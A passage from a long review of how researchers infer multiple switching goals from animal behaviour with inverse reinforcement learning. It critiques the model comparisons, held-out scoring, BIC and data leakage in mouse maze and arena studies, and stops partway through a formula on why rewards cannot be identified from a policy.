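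Limited to four intentions and given no labels, the model divided the recordings into phases that the researchers named approaching or departing, grasping, carrying, and idling. The boundaries between phases were sharp and similar across objects and settings. When the researchers allowed five or more intentions, the extra ones captured brief gripper adjustments that were hard to name.

These phases are less like goals in the ordinary sense than the mouse's trips to the port are. A person putting a pot in a sink approaches the pot, grasps it and carries it, but wants the same thing throughout. The model gives each phase its own reward function because it can represent "already holding the pot" only through what the grouped images capture. Sheng and colleagues suggest that artificial agents, like biological ones, switch between discrete goals. But people were controlling the arm, so the recordings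 are evidence about how human operators divide up a task, not about the robot's own goals.

### Learning and moving targets

In SWIRL and PRISM, the mouse can switch between intentions, but each intention's reward function stays the same throughout the data. An animal's experience may also change the rewards themselves. The 2024 study by Jha and colleagues left out the period in which the mice were learning the maze, but their 2026 preprint includes learning. Its framework allows objectives either to switch, as in the mice hunting crickets, or to change gradually with experience. In mice learning a labyrinth with cues, the inferred rewards changed as learning progressed. For both groups of mice, the fitted models predicted held-out actions, and simulated animals that followed the models reproduced key features of the real animals' performance.

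The contrast suggests that goals can change abruptly in some behaviour and gradually in other behaviour. A hunting mouse may switch goals within a trial, while the rewards of a learning mouse may shift over a much longer period. But the gradual change during learning might instead reflect a change in what the mouse knows. A mouse that learns what a cue means will choose different turns even if it still wants the same thing. A model that assumes the animal already knows where its actions lead can only represent this improvement as a change in reward.

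Another animal's movements can create a similar ambiguity. In *MA-UITD*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) inferred reward functions for pairs of mice that had to go to the same zone of an arena to be rewarded. With training, one mouse in each pair became the leader and the other the follower. The researchers modelled each mouse with a single, fixed reward function based on its own position, its partner's position and the distance between them. The leaders' inferred rewards depended mainly on their own position. The followers' rose strongly when the mice were close together, and at short distances the followers valued closeness more than the leaders did. The study included only five pairs, and the researchers chose the three features in advance.

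A constant goal can look like a changing one. The follower may only want to stay close to the leader, but it changes direction each time the leader heads for a different zone. A model given only the follower's path would probably divide it into a series of intentions, one for each zone.

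## How much better do models with several goals predict unseen behaviour?

A model that allows three intentions will usually find three, whether or not the mouse has three goals. Researchers therefore check whether the extra intentions help to predict trajectories left out of the fitting. On long recordings of the thirsty mice, a model with a single reward function scores the same as one that always gives the mouse's actual move a probability of 42 per cent. With three intentions, the equivalent figure is 48 per cent for SWIRL and 52 per cent for PRISM. It is unclear how much of this gain comes from having several goals, because most published comparisons change other things at the same time. PRISM's score may also be inflated, because its network receives the move the model is supposed to predict.

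### Predicting one move at a time

Researchers typically fit a model to about 80 per cent of the trajectories, then go through the rest move by move. Before each move, the model may use the mouse's current location and everything the mouse did earlier in that trajectory. The probability it gives to an action is

P(a | the past) = the sum over k of P(intention k | the past) × πₖ(a | sₜ)

The reward functions and switching probabilities stay fixed during the test. Only the probabilities of the intentions change, because each new move is evidence about the mouse's current goal.

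Take the earlier example of a mouse that wants either water or to go home. After one move deeper into the maze, the probability that it wants water at the next step is 0.82. A mouse that wants water moves deeper with probability 0.9, and one that wants to go home does so with probability 0.1, so the model predicts another move deeper with probability

0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.756

If the mouse moves deeper again, the prediction for the third move rises to 0.80. The first move had a probability of 0.5, so the average score for the three moves is −0.40, compared with −0.69 for a model that always gives each direction a probability of 0.5. But if the mouse had turned back at the second move, that move would have scored −1.41. Confident predictions improve the score of a model with several goals only if the mouse usually keeps the same goal for a while.

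The forward pass of a hidden Markov model already contains these predictions. Their product equals the sum of the final values f(k) over all the intentions, and Ke and colleagues use the logarithm of that sum as their test score. The responsibilities from the full forward-backward algorithm would not be a fair substitute, because they are calculated using the move being predicted and the moves after it.

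A model's score can depend on which data are held out for testing. Ashwood and colleagues held out 40 of their 200 runs by thirsty mice, only about 800 moves, so a few odd runs could shift the average. Sheng and colleagues reduced this problem with *cross-validation*, dividing their data into five parts, testing on each in turn and averaging the scores.

### A penalty for extra parameters

The *Bayesian information criterion* (BIC) is another way to guard against models that are too flexible. It uses the data the model was fitted to, and adds a penalty for each parameter, meaning each number that the fitting procedure can adjust:

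BIC = (number of parameters) × log(number of decisions) − 2 × (log-likelihood)

Lower values are better. An extra parameter is worthwhile only if it raises the total log-likelihood by at least half the logarithm of the number of decisions.

The 200 selected runs contain about 4,000 decisions, so each parameter has to raise the log-likelihood by about 4.1. An extra intention in HIQL has 508 parameters, a reward for each of four actions at 127 nodes, so it would have to raise the log-likelihood by about 2,100, or 0.53 per decision. But one constant at each node has no effect on behaviour. Without these constants, an intention has 381 parameters and the required gain falls to 0.40 per decision, so whether the extra intention is justified can depend on how the researcher counts parameters. The penalty is also the same for every node, although most of the selected runs follow one route and provide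 hardly any data about the rest of the maze.

### Drifting goals against fixed ones

Ashwood and colleagues compared DIRL with two methods that assume a fixed reward function: ordinary maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning and a version that calculates rewards with a neural network. DIRL predicted the held-out runs much better for both the thirsty mice and the other mice. Its score began to level off at two reward maps for the thirsty mice and was highest at two for the others.

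The researchers also simulated 200 runs of eight steps with each fitted model and counted how many reached the water port. With DIRL, 191 did, compared with none for either of the two fixed-reward models. Of the 200 real runs, 199 reached the port within eight steps.

A fixed policy was almost certain to fail this test. At best, it has a 1 in 64 chance of getting through the six junctions without a mistake, so about three in 200 simulated mice would do so. The real number would be lower, because the model must also account for the time the real mice spent at the entrance, which makes it slow to leave. The test also covers only the outward half of the trip, so a rule that sent every mouse to the port for eight seconds would pass even if it included nothing about what the mouse wanted next.

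Ashwood and colleagues weakened the held-out test by choosing DIRL's settings according to their score on the same held-out runs they used to compare the models. These settings included the number of maps, the discount factor, the penalty on large rewards and the learning rates. Leaving aside the number of maps and the size of the random steps in the weights, the ranges they searched allow 135 combinations, compared with 20 for ordinary maximum entropy. Trying more combinations tends to raise the best score by luck alone. Luck probably can't explain DIRL's large lead over the fixed-reward models, but two maps and three scored about the same, so luck could easily determine which scored higher.

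The selection of runs is a bigger concern. The researchers measured the difference between two runs by counting how many nodes they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. They then clustered the runs, treating those within three edits as neighbours for the thirsty mice, and kept only the largest cluster. Because they did this before dividing the runs into training and held-out sets, almost every held-out run closely resembles some of the training runs. A good score shows that the model has learned a stereotyped trip to the water and back, but it is weak evidence that the model could predict the much more varied behaviour in the rest of the night.

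### Better goals or a better solver?

Zhu and colleagues fitted HIQL to the same selected runs and found that it predicted held-out behaviour better than DIRL for both groups of mice. For the thirsty mice, HIQL's score rose substantially with more intentions, while DIRL's rose only a little with more maps. For the other group, DIRL's score did not improve with more maps. HIQL's BIC, which penalises extra parameters, was lowest at two intentions for both groups. With more than one intention, it was also consistently lower than DIRL's for the thirsty mice, so extra parameters alone do not explain HIQL's lead.

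But the two methods differ in more than how goals change. HIQL's solver, inverse action-value iteration, gave better predictions in the simulated grid even when each method had only one intention. HIQL also has a reward for every action at every node, while DIRL has one reward per node in each map. This lets HIQL match the mice's choices more closely even if both methods infer the same goals. HIQL also estimates when the goals switch separately for each run.

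DIRL with one map is not a true single-goal baseline either, because in the model as Ashwood and colleagues define it, the weight on the map can change over time and become negative. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless describe it as equivalent to maximum entropy with a fixed reward. Suppose the only map has a reward of 1 at the port and −1 at the entrance. The mouse should go to the port and avoid the entrance when the weight is 8, and do the opposite when it is −8. One map can therefore describe the whole trip to the water and back. This may be why adding maps helped DIRL so little, and it means the number of maps need not equal the number of goals.

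The researchers also chose the best of ten starting points for HIQL by test score, which raised its result. If ten runs differed only by luck, with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best would on average score about 0.03 above the typical run. For DIRL, they used the settings that Ashwood and her co-authors had found to work best. HIQL may well still lead under a fairer procedure, but the published comparison does not isolate the benefit of switching between goals.

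Comparing versions of one method is more informative. In the task with two water spouts, Zhu and colleagues varied only the number of intentions in HIQL, and versions with several intentions predicted held-out choices substantially better than the version with one. Ke and colleagues compared versions of SWIRL that share a solver. In the labyrinth, the score improved when they let the switching probabilities depend on location, and again when they let the rewards depend on the previous location. However, both additions concern memory and do not change the number of intentions.

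A baseline can be unsound even when it shares a framework with the models it is compared to. In a second experiment, Ke and colleagues modelled mice in an empty arena, with nine types of behaviour as the states and the choice of the next behaviour as the action. The baseline, a single-reward model, scored −2.206, slightly worse than the −2.197 from guessing evenly among the nine actions. It should have done better, because a reward for each pair of state and action could reproduce how often the mice went from one behaviour to another. All the versions with several intentions beat this baseline, but a table of those frequencies would have beaten it too.

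### Scores on long recordings

The clearest figures for the labyrinth come from the 238 stretches of 500 steps, which contain 119,000 moves by the ten thirsty mice. Because these stretches include wandering as well as direct trips, their scores are not comparable with those of DIRL and HIQL on the selected runs. Using five-fold cross-validation, Sheng and colleagues fitted PRISM with one to six intentions:

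| Intentions | Score on training data | Score on held-out data | Equivalent probability of the actual move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.868 | −0.871 | 42% |
| 2 | −0.754 | −0.760 | 47% |
| 3 | −0.638 | −0.646 | 52% |
| 4 | −0.581 | −0.587 | 56% |
| 5 | −0.537 | −0.546 | 58% |
| 6 | −0.512 | −0.521 | 59% |

The last column is the exponential of the held-out score. It differs from the share of moves the model predicts correctly because a few confident mistakes can lower it sharply.

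With three intentions, PRISM's score rounds to −0.65, and Sheng and colleagues give −0.73 for the version of SWIRL whose rewards depend on the current and previous locations. For a single move, the difference of 0.08 amounts to giving the mouse's actual choice a probability of 52 per cent rather than 48. Over 500 steps it adds up to 40, which makes the mouse's actual path more than 10¹⁷ times as probable under PRISM. Small differences in these scores can therefore be strong evidence about which model fits better, even when neither model would be much more useful than the other for guessing the next turn.

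However, the comparison gives PRISM an advantage because it leaves out the versions of SWIRL with longer memories, which predict better. The two methods also use different solvers. The result therefore does not show that a learned memory is better than a fixed number of recent locations.

All six versions in PRISM's own table use the same solver, which avoids the problem of comparing different solvers. Going from one intention to three raises the score by 0.22, almost three times PRISM's lead over SWIRL. This would be the best available estimate of how much several goals help if PRISM's scores were true predictions.

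### When the input contains the answer

PRISM's network receives the mouse's current action before it outputs the probabilities of the intentions. This is harmless for dividing up a finished recording, but when the model is scored on predicting an action, the network should receive only earlier actions. Sheng and colleagues do not state that they withhold the current action when they calculate the scores, and they link to no code that would show whether they do.

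Suppose a mouse at a junction turns left or right at random with equal probability. A model that predicts each turn without seeing it cannot achieve an average log-likelihood above −0.693 over many turns. But suppose a model has two intentions, one under which the mouse goes left with probability 0.9 and one under which it goes right with probability 0.9. If the network that selects the intention receives the current turn as input, it can select the first intention whenever the mouse goes left and the second whenever it goes right. The model then gives every turn a probability of 0.9 and scores −0.105, even though it cannot predict turns better than chance.

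The fitting procedure would push the network towards this solution. If the network starts by giving each intention a probability of one half, the first intention's responsibility for a left turn is 0.9, so the next round trains the network to output 0.9 whenever its input contains a left turn. Combining this output with the same turn again raises the responsibility to 0.988, and the round after that raises it to 0.999. Meanwhile, refitting the policies to these responsibilities makes one intention always go left and the other always go right, so the score approaches zero, which is perfect prediction.

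Testing on held-out data does not remove this problem, because the network receives the current action in the test trajectories too. More intentions would make it worse. If a mouse chose at random among four moves, two intentions could cover two moves each and score −0.693 instead of −1.386, and four intentions could cover one each and score close to zero. A single-intention model gains nothing, because the network has only one intention to select. An undelayed input would therefore raise every score in PRISM's table except the single-goal baseline, and could make the score rise steadily with the number of intentions, as it does in the table.

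Several facts suggest that any such effect in the labyrinth is limited. With four intentions, PRISM scores −0.587, far from zero. The penalties on changes in the network's output also discourage it from choosing a new intention for every move. When Sheng and colleagues replaced the recurrent network with a Transformer that had the same inputs, it scored −0.871, no better than a single intention. Access to the current action therefore does not guarantee a high score. They also report that a preliminary version for real-time use, which relies on the previous step's observation, fitted about as well as the original, but they give no figures for it.

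Anyone with the fitted model could check for the problem by replacing the recorded action with each alternative, calculating its score and adding up the corresponding probabilities for all the possible actions. Before a move, these must add up to 1. In the coin example, a left turn would get 0.9 if it happened and so would a right turn, which makes 1.8.

Until someone does this, SWIRL provides a more cautious estimate of the gain, because its forward pass predicts each action without first using that action to infer the current intention. SWIRL scores −0.73 and the single-reward model −0.87, a difference of 0.14, which is equivalent to raising the probability given to each move from 42 to 48 per cent. The extra goals may not account for all of this gain, because SWIRL also differs from the single-reward model in its solver and its memory.

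### Choosing the number of intentions

The held-out score in the table is best with six intentions, the most that Sheng and colleagues tried, and more might have improved it further. They chose three, arguing that the task has two obvious events, visits to the water and visits home, and that exploration accounts for a third intention. They also say the score reaches a plateau at four, but the table shows it still improving, though more slowly. The gain from three intentions to six is 0.125, slightly more than the gain from one to two.

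Ke and colleagues also kept three intentions, although their full model's score levelled off only beyond four. They left out a goal that nearly duplicated another, as Ashwood and colleagues did with their third map. Both groups used the score to rule out models with too few goals, then judged for themselves when another goal was no longer worth adding.

The held-out score can keep rising as intentions are added because the dataset has 119,000 moves. With that much data, even a minor regularity in the mice's behaviour can improve prediction, and an extra intention may capture it whether or not it corresponds to a goal. If there were only a few hundred moves, an unnecessary intention would fit chance patterns in the training data and predict the held-out moves less well. The training and held-out scores in the table never differ by more than 0.01, so there is little sign of overfitting even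 with six intentions.

BIC does not support the choice of three intentions either. Each further intention in PRISM adds 508 rewards and 129 parameters in the last layer of the network. Each of the five fits uses about 95,200 moves, so the training score would have to rise by about 0.038 per move to justify the extra parameters. The fourth intention adds 0.056, the fifth 0.044 and the sixth only 0.025, so five intentions would have the best BIC. But going from one intention to two also requires the network itself, which has about 50,000 parameters. The penalty for those is about 3 per move, more than twice the difference between guessing among four moves and predicting perfectly. With that penalty included, a single intention would have a better BIC than any version of PRISM with more. BIC is therefore of little help with a model of this kind, because it can favour either one goal or five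 for the same data, depending on whether the network's parameters are counted.

HIQL's minimum at two intentions may also depend on the data used. The selected runs are short trips, and with only 4,000 decisions the penalty per decision for an extra intention is about 20 times as large as it would be with 119,000. The same mice could therefore appear to have two goals in one study and more in another that used more of their behaviour.

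### A cleaner comparison

To measure what additional goals contribute, a researcher should change only the number of goals and keep the trajectories, the definition of an action, the solver, the type of reward and the available memory the same. The researcher should fit the single-goal baseline as carefully as the other models, and it should predict at least as well as a simple table of how often the mice took each action at each place. Every model should predict each move before receiving it.

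The researcher should split the data into three parts: one to fit the models, one to choose their settings, starting points and number of intentions, and one used only for the final score. If there are few trajectories, the researcher can rotate the parts, as in ordinary cross-validation, as long as each fit is tested on data that wasn't used to train it or make these choices.

The final test should also hold out whole mice. The 238 stretches come from only ten mice, about 24 from each. If a researcher assigns them to the five parts at random, nearly every test stretch comes from a mouse that also appears in the training data, and it may begin where a training stretch ends. The model can then benefit from having learned that mouse's favourite routes and turning habits. Fitting the model to nine mice and predicting the tenth would show whether the inferred goals carry over to a new animal.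 They may not carry over equally well to every mouse, since Jha and colleagues found that only half of the thirsty mice regularly used all three inferred states.

A model meant to describe one particular mouse should be tested on that mouse, not on a new animal. The researcher could fit the model to the earlier part of the night and test it on a continuous block from later on, with a gap between the two. The mouse may be less thirsty by then, so the test would also show whether a model that depends on how often each goal was active earlier still predicts well when those frequencies change.

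Results for each mouse would also make the uncertainty clearer. The 119,000 moves come from only ten mice, and moves by the same mouse are not independent, so the sample size for conclusions about mice in general is ten. If each mouse's results were equally likely to favour either model, all ten would favour the model with several goals only once in 1,024 experiments on average. A separate score for junctions would show how much of the gain comes from places where the mouse has a real choice. Most of the materials for such a study already exist, since the recordings are public and the code for DIRL, HIQL and SWIRL is available.

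## Does better prediction show that the animal has several goals?

If two models assign the same probabilities to a mouse's moves, they get the same held-out score, even if their rewards differ. The labyrinth scores can therefore support the claim that a mouse's behaviour follows more than one policy, but the claim that each policy serves its own goal needs other evidence. In the task with two water spouts, for example, a mouse that wanted only water could have used all three policies that Zhu and colleagues found.

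Even the number of policies depends on how the researcher defines the state. A mouse that runs back and forth between the entrance and the port needs two policies if the state is only the current junction. If the state also includes the previous junction, the mouse needs only one policy, which is to keep going the same way and turn round at the port and the entrance. So part of the gain that Ke and colleagues found over a single-reward baseline without memory could come from information about which way the mouse was going.

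### One goal and a changing body

A mouse that drinks when it is thirsty and goes home when it is not may have a single goal, to keep its body in good condition. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive rewards from such a goal. Each bodily variable, such as temperature or glucose, has an ideal level. The animal's *drive* measures how far its body is from all of these levels, and an outcome is rewarding if it reduces the drive:

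drive = the m-th root of (the sum over all variables of |ideal level − current level|ⁿ)

reward = drive before the outcome − drive after it

Suppose m is 2, n is 4 and water is the only variable. A mouse 5 units short of water has a drive of 25. One unit of water reduces the drive to 16, so the reward is 9. The same drink gives a reward of 1 to a mouse only 1 unit short, and −1 to a mouse already at its ideal level. The port's value therefore changes between visits, although the animal's objective stays the same. Keramati and Gutkin prove that if the animal discounts the future, the behaviour that collects the most reward also minimises the discounted sum of its drive.

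Any model with several reward functions can be rewritten with a single reward function that depends on both place and bodily state. If intention k gives place s the reward rₖ(s), the single function gives the same reward to the pair (s, k), where k now stands for a bodily state. The mouse then has one goal and a changing body, rather than two goals it switches between. Similarly, a driver who stops at red lights and goes at green ones does not change goals at every junction, because the colour of the light is part of the situation. The recordings of the labyrinth mice do not include thirst, so a model can only represent it as a change in what the mouse wants.

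The relevant bodily state may also be more complicated than a shortage of water. Liu, Namkung and colleagues (2026), in *A learned oral signal drives long-lasting thirst satiation*, studied animals that drank without absorbing the water. Drinking still quietened the neurons that promote thirst, in proportion to the amount drunk, for tens of minutes. This effect faded when the animals repeatedly drank without absorbing anything, which suggests that thirst relief is a learned prediction about the body. A single-goal model of the labyrinth mice would have to include that prediction as well as the amount of water in the animal.

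Bodily need alone does not seem to explain when mice switch, though. Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023), in *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, gave hungry and thirsty mice a series of choices between a food spout and a water spout. The drive formula above predicts that such a mouse will alternate. If it is 5 units short of both, one drink makes the next unit of food worth about 7.1 and the next unit of water only 3.1. Instead, the mice chose the same spout many times in a row and then suddenly switched. When their needs were roughly balanced, they repeated their last choice more than 90 per cent of the time. Both spouts were within reach of the tongue, so switching took almost no effort, and avoiding effort can't explain this persistence.

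Richman and colleagues also recorded from hundreds of neurons at once. About 20 per cent of them carried information about the mouse's next choice in the second before an odour signalled that food and water were available. The researchers then used light to activate thirst neurons when no spouts or odours were present. On average, brain activity moved towards the pattern that preceded choices of water, but during some periods of stimulation it did not visibly change. In a related test, hungry mice that switched to water during stimulation often kept choosing it for at least ten seconds afterwards.

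This is better evidence for something like an intention than a prediction score, because the researchers observed the state without relying on the behaviour and could shift it in a chosen direction. They also found that a mouse's previous choice predicted its next one better than its needs did. That comparison is less convincing, because they measured hunger and thirst at each moment by how much the mouse went on to eat and drink before it was full. A better measure of need might have predicted its choices better.

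The experiment still does not settle how many goals a mouse has. In the mathematical model Richman and colleagues propose, hunger and thirst shape a single landscape, and random noise moves the brain's activity between a region for food and a region for water. One can describe these regions as two goals or as two ways for one system to look after the body.

### Planning for the next need

The two descriptions make different predictions if the animal plans ahead. HIQL calculates the value of an action under intention k from that intention's rewards alone:

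Qₖ(s, a) = rₖ(s, a) + γ × (the highest Qₖ of any action at s′)

The mouse in this model chooses as if its current intention will last for ever. An animal with one overall goal would take into account that its needs will change:

Q(s, k, a) = rₖ(s, a) + γ × (the sum over j of P(k → j) × the highest Q of any action at s′ when the bodily state is j)

Suppose a mouse that isn't thirsty can rest in either of two equally comfortable chambers, one a single step from water and the other five steps away. It will become thirsty ten steps after it enters, water will then be worth 10, and γ is 0.95. Under the first equation, it chooses each chamber half the time. Under the second, the nearer chamber's value is higher by 10 × (0.95¹¹ − 0.95¹⁵), or about 1.06, so a Boltzmann policy chooses it 74 per cent of the time.

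In DIRL and SWIRL, the animal also plans as if its current rewards will last. Ashwood and colleagues considered an alternative for DIRL in which the mouse maximises the rewards it will actually have at each later time. They kept the simpler version partly because it allows the policies for all time steps to be calculated in parallel. They also thought it unclear whether mice know their future rewards or use their present ones as an approximation, and left the question to later research.

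Researchers are unlikely to be able to answer this question from existing recordings. If a mouse prefers to rest near the water port, a switching model can reproduce the preference by giving that place a higher reward under the "explore" intention. An experiment would have to change the mouse's future need while keeping its present need and surroundings the same.

One design would use the two chambers and two tones. The experimenters activate the mouse's thirst neurons a minute after the first tone and do nothing after the second. Once the mouse has learned this, it hears one of the tones while it isn't thirsty and chooses a chamber. A model in which the mouse plans as if its current intention will last predicts the same choice after both tones. A mouse that prepares for its next need should choose the chamber near the water more often after the first tone. The experimenters could then move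 the water to the other chamber, let the mouse find it there in separate sessions, and test whether its preference switches at once. A mouse that had only learned to turn left after the first tone would keep turning left.

The experimenters would also need to record from the thirst neurons while the mouse chooses, because if the tone itself made the mouse thirsty, a switching model could explain the result as an early change of intention. *A normative framework dissociates need and motivation in hypothalamic neurons* links need and motivation to different groups of neurons and tests the distinction by stimulating them, which gives some reason to think this kind of check is possible.

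Some evidence suggests that animals prepare for needs they do not yet have. Keramati and Gutkin discuss an experiment in which a cue preceded daily injections of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the animals received the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal because their bodies had learned to counteract the drop in advance. Keramati and Gutkin predict that animals can learn to do the same with voluntary actions, such as pressing a lever for warmth when a cue signals cold.

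A test of voluntary choice in rats gave the opposite result. Naqshbandi and Roberts (2006, *Anticipation of future events in squirrel monkeys (Saimiri sciureus) and rats*) removed the water bottles of monkeys and rats that were not thirsty and offered them a smaller or a larger amount of food. Eating made the animals thirsty, and choosing the smaller amount brought the water back sooner. The monkeys switched their preference to the smaller amount, but the rats kept choosing the larger. *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?*, a 2021 review, mentions no other test of this kind in non-primate mammals.

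If mice behave like those rats, the planning in HIQL and DIRL may be a good approximation for them. But a mouse's failure to prepare would not show that it has several goals, because it might have one goal and a short planning horizon, or might never learn that its choice affects how long it will be thirsty. The experiment would be more informative if the mice did prepare, because that would count against any model in which the animal plans for each goal separately.

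### Habits without goals

A policy may also serve no goal. Rosenberg and colleagues found turning habits that predict much of what mice do in the labyrinth without reference to any destination. Ke and colleagues provide the best test of whether adding rewards predicts behaviour better than such habits do. They fitted SWIRL to mice wandering in an empty arena.

The data described each mouse's behaviour as a sequence of *syllables*, short recurring movements such as grooming, sniffing or rearing. Ke and colleagues kept the nine most common syllables and used 159 sequences of 300 syllables each. They compared SWIRL with two hidden Markov models that have no rewards. In those models, each hidden mode is a set of probabilities for the next syllable given the current one. All versions of SWIRL predicted held-out sequences better than these models, and Ke and colleagues conclude that learning rewards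 helps to explain the behaviour.

The researchers' own mathematics makes it hard to accept that better prediction shows the mouse has several goals. An action in this experiment is the choice of the next syllable, and they point out that this makes SWIRL's policy the same as the table of probabilities in a hidden Markov model. A hidden Markov model can therefore contain any table that SWIRL derives from rewards, so the difference in score would have to come from how the researchers fitted the models. For example, fitting rewards might keep the probabilities of rare transitions away from zero, which helps on new data whether or not the mouse has goals.

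Two other results give little sign of long-range planning. First, the versions with a memory of the previous syllable scored lower, though Ke and colleagues attribute this to merging repeated syllables when they prepared the data, which removed information about how much time had passed. Second, they got very similar results when they refitted the model with a discount factor of 0.7 instead of 0.95, even though a reward ten steps away keeps about 60 per cent of its value at 0.95 and only 3 per cent at 0.7. Either the mice were not working towards anything that far ahead, or the rewards are so flexible that we cannot tell from the data whether they were.

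The most interesting support for the rewards comes from recordings of dopamine levels in the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region involved in learning and selecting actions. Ke and colleagues compared the average dopamine fluctuations with the reward maps of their best model, which had five modes. The correlations were 0.48 and 0.40 for two of the maps, and 0.27, 0.18 and 0.04 for the others. Even the strongest correlation accounts for less than a quarter of the variation.

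The study that produced the recordings, *Spontaneous behaviour is structured by reinforcement without explicit reward*, found that rises in dopamine affect how often mice use each syllable and in what order. A later review, *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine*, reports that when the researchers stimulated dopamine neurons each time a mouse performed a chosen syllable, the mouse used that syllable more and continued to do so after the stimulation stopped.

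But we would also expect a habit to form this way. Dopamine reinforces a movement and the mouse repeats it, without needing to want anything the movement leads to. The correlations could arise even if the inferred rewards measured only frequency, because SWIRL tends to give higher rewards to common transitions, and the original study found that dopamine is related to how often mice use a syllable. Ke and colleagues could check this by correlating dopamine with the transition probabilities of the hidden Markov models. If those correlations were just as high, the inferred rewards would add nothing beyond frequency.

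### Extra intentions that repair a wrong model

Ecologists met a similar problem when they used hidden Markov models to divide the movements of wild animals into states such as resting, foraging and travelling. When they used statistical criteria to choose the number of states, they kept getting more than they could interpret. Pohle, Langrock and colleagues (2017) explain in *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models* that this can happen when a model leaves out some real feature of the data, because extra states can then capture what the model could not otherwise represent.

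They simulated an animal with two states, one with short steps and one with long steps. In seven scenarios they added a complication that the fitted models ignored. For each scenario they generated 100 data sets of 5,000 steps, fitted models with two to five states and recorded how many states each criterion selected. The criteria were BIC, the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the integrated completed likelihood (ICL). AIC has a smaller penalty than BIC, 2 per parameter, and is designed to select the model that best predicts new data. ICL also favours states that are easy to tell apart. The table gives the percentage of data sets for which each criterion selected two states.

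| What the fitted models left out | AIC | BIC | ICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37 | 100 | 100 |
| A few extreme measurement errors | 0 | 30 | 58 |
| The true distribution of step lengths in one state | 0 | 0 | 26 |
| The effect of the time of day on switching | 0 | 14 | 100 |
| Differences between individuals | 3 | 79 | 96 |
| The typical duration of one state | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| The influence of the state before last | 0 | 2 | 92 |
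| Gradual changes in step length within a state | 0 | 5 | 100 |

The AIC column matters most for the mice. Pohle and colleagues note that AIC and cross-validated likelihood are equivalent in large samples. Choosing a model by its held-out score should therefore give too many intentions, for the same reasons. This would help explain why PRISM's score was still rising at six intentions.

Several of these complications probably occur in the labyrinth. Thirst changes through the night, and two successive "water" intentions can represent a direct run of exactly six moves better than one can. When Pohle and colleagues gave one state a typical duration, the third state in the fitted model was nearly a copy of another. Their average step lengths were 0.54 and 0.47, compared with 0.50 for the true state. Ashwood and colleagues and Ke and colleagues left out duplicate maps that may have arisen in the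 same way.

An extra state can still be useful without being a goal. In the scenario with measurement errors, the third state absorbed the errors and made the estimates for the other two more accurate. The "explore" intention might similarly absorb whatever does not fit the trips to the port and home, leaving cleaner maps of those two destinations.

Better criteria can solve part of the problem. In simulations with three true states, *Improved order selection method for hidden Markov models* (2024) found that both AIC and BIC chose four states in all 100 data sets with outliers, while a method with a different penalty always chose three. ICL did well in most of the scenarios above, but Pohle and colleagues warn that it can miss real states that look alike, such as resting and foraging. Seeking water and exploring could be just as hard to separate, since a mouse often makes the same turn for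 either reason. Pohle and colleagues doubt that any formal criterion will work everywhere, and recommend considering the purpose of the study, knowledge of the animal and checks of where the model fits badly. The purpose matters because a surplus state is acceptable for forecasting the next step but would inflate a count of the animal's goals.

### Differences between animals, and learning

When researchers pool data from several animals, differences between the animals can look like changes of goal. Pohle and colleagues simulated tracks for ten animals that differed only in how far they tended to move when active. Selection by AIC gave more than two states 97 per cent of the time. If some labyrinth mice usually explore the left half of the maze and others the right, a pooled model could include two exploring intentions even though no mouse switches between them. Jha and colleagues fitted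 each thirsty mouse separately and still found several states in each, so differences between mice cannot be the whole explanation.

Learning can have the same effect within one animal. Liu, Geadah and Pillow (2025), in *Flexible inference for animal learning rules using neural networks*, modelled mice learning to turn a wheel according to which side of a screen showed a stimulus. In their model, the weight a mouse gives the stimulus changes a little after every trial, by a rule that a neural network infers from the data. As the weight rises from 0 to 3, the mouse's accuracy on the clearest stimulus rises from 50 to 95 per cent. A model with two fixed policies would probably divide this improvement into an early intention and a late one, although the mouse sought the same reward throughout. For mice left out of the fitting, the learning model also predicted choices better than standard learning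 rules did.

We can test whether learning explains a change in policy by checking whether the mouse returns to its earlier policies. An animal that has learned a task does not usually go back to behaving like a beginner, but the labyrinth mice alternate between the port and the entrance all night, so learning is a poor explanation for the "water" and "home" intentions. Learning is harder to exclude in the empty arena, where two of the five modes that Ke and colleagues found became steadily more common over time. Both modes favoured pausing, and the mice may just have been getting used to the arena.

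*Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (Kutscher, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a study of fruit flies, shows how one objective can produce a range of policies. The researchers trained artificial agents in a simulated fly body with 20 different objectives, such as seeking novelty or gaining control over what the agent senses. None included an external reward. They then compared the agents with nine real flies that had each walked on a ball in the dark for half an hour. Some of these flies mostly turned left and others mostly right.

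The best overall match was an objective called DIAYN ("diversity is all you need"), which trains one network to carry out many *skills*, each identified by a label. An agent earns more reward when a second network can identify the skill in use from the agent's sensations, and when the agent's actions are hard to predict. Nine of these skills had a spread of turning preferences similar to that of the nine flies. Kutscher and colleagues suggest that each fly may keep to one strategy while the population explores widely. Fitting a model with several intentions to the pooled data from the flies might produce one goal of turning left and another of turning right.

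DIAYN also shows how much the number of goals depends on how the agent is described. An agent given a skill label is rewarded for being recognisable as that skill, so nine skills have nine different reward functions. If the label is part of the state, there is only one reward function.

Behaviour alone was not enough to choose between the 20 objectives. In the real flies, activity in one brain region predicted the direction of a turn 8 to 15 seconds ahead with 66.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 60.5 per cent for their movements alone. For DIAYN the figures were 82.1 and 74.7 per cent, which are higher but in about the same ratio. The movements of an agent trained to seek out what it could not yet predict were 92 per cent accurate in predicting its next turn, but its internal activity did not match the flies' brain signal. The comparison somewhat favours the agents, because the researchers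 tested seven sets of internal activity for each agent but only one brain region in the flies. With 20 objectives and nine flies, the best match may also be partly due to luck.

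## Is the recovered reward what the animal wants?

Even if researchers knew a mouse's policy exactly, and the mouse really did follow a single goal, they could not work out its rewards. More recordings in the same maze would not help, because infinitely many reward functions give the same probability to every action at every node. Under some of them the mouse wants water, and under others it wants only to make the turns it makes.

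### One policy, many rewards

The formula that Shehab and colleagues used for rewards that change over time has a simpler version for fixed rewards. Take any policy π that gives every action some chance, choose any number V(s) for each state, and define the reward as

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ × (the average of V(s′) over the possible next states s′)

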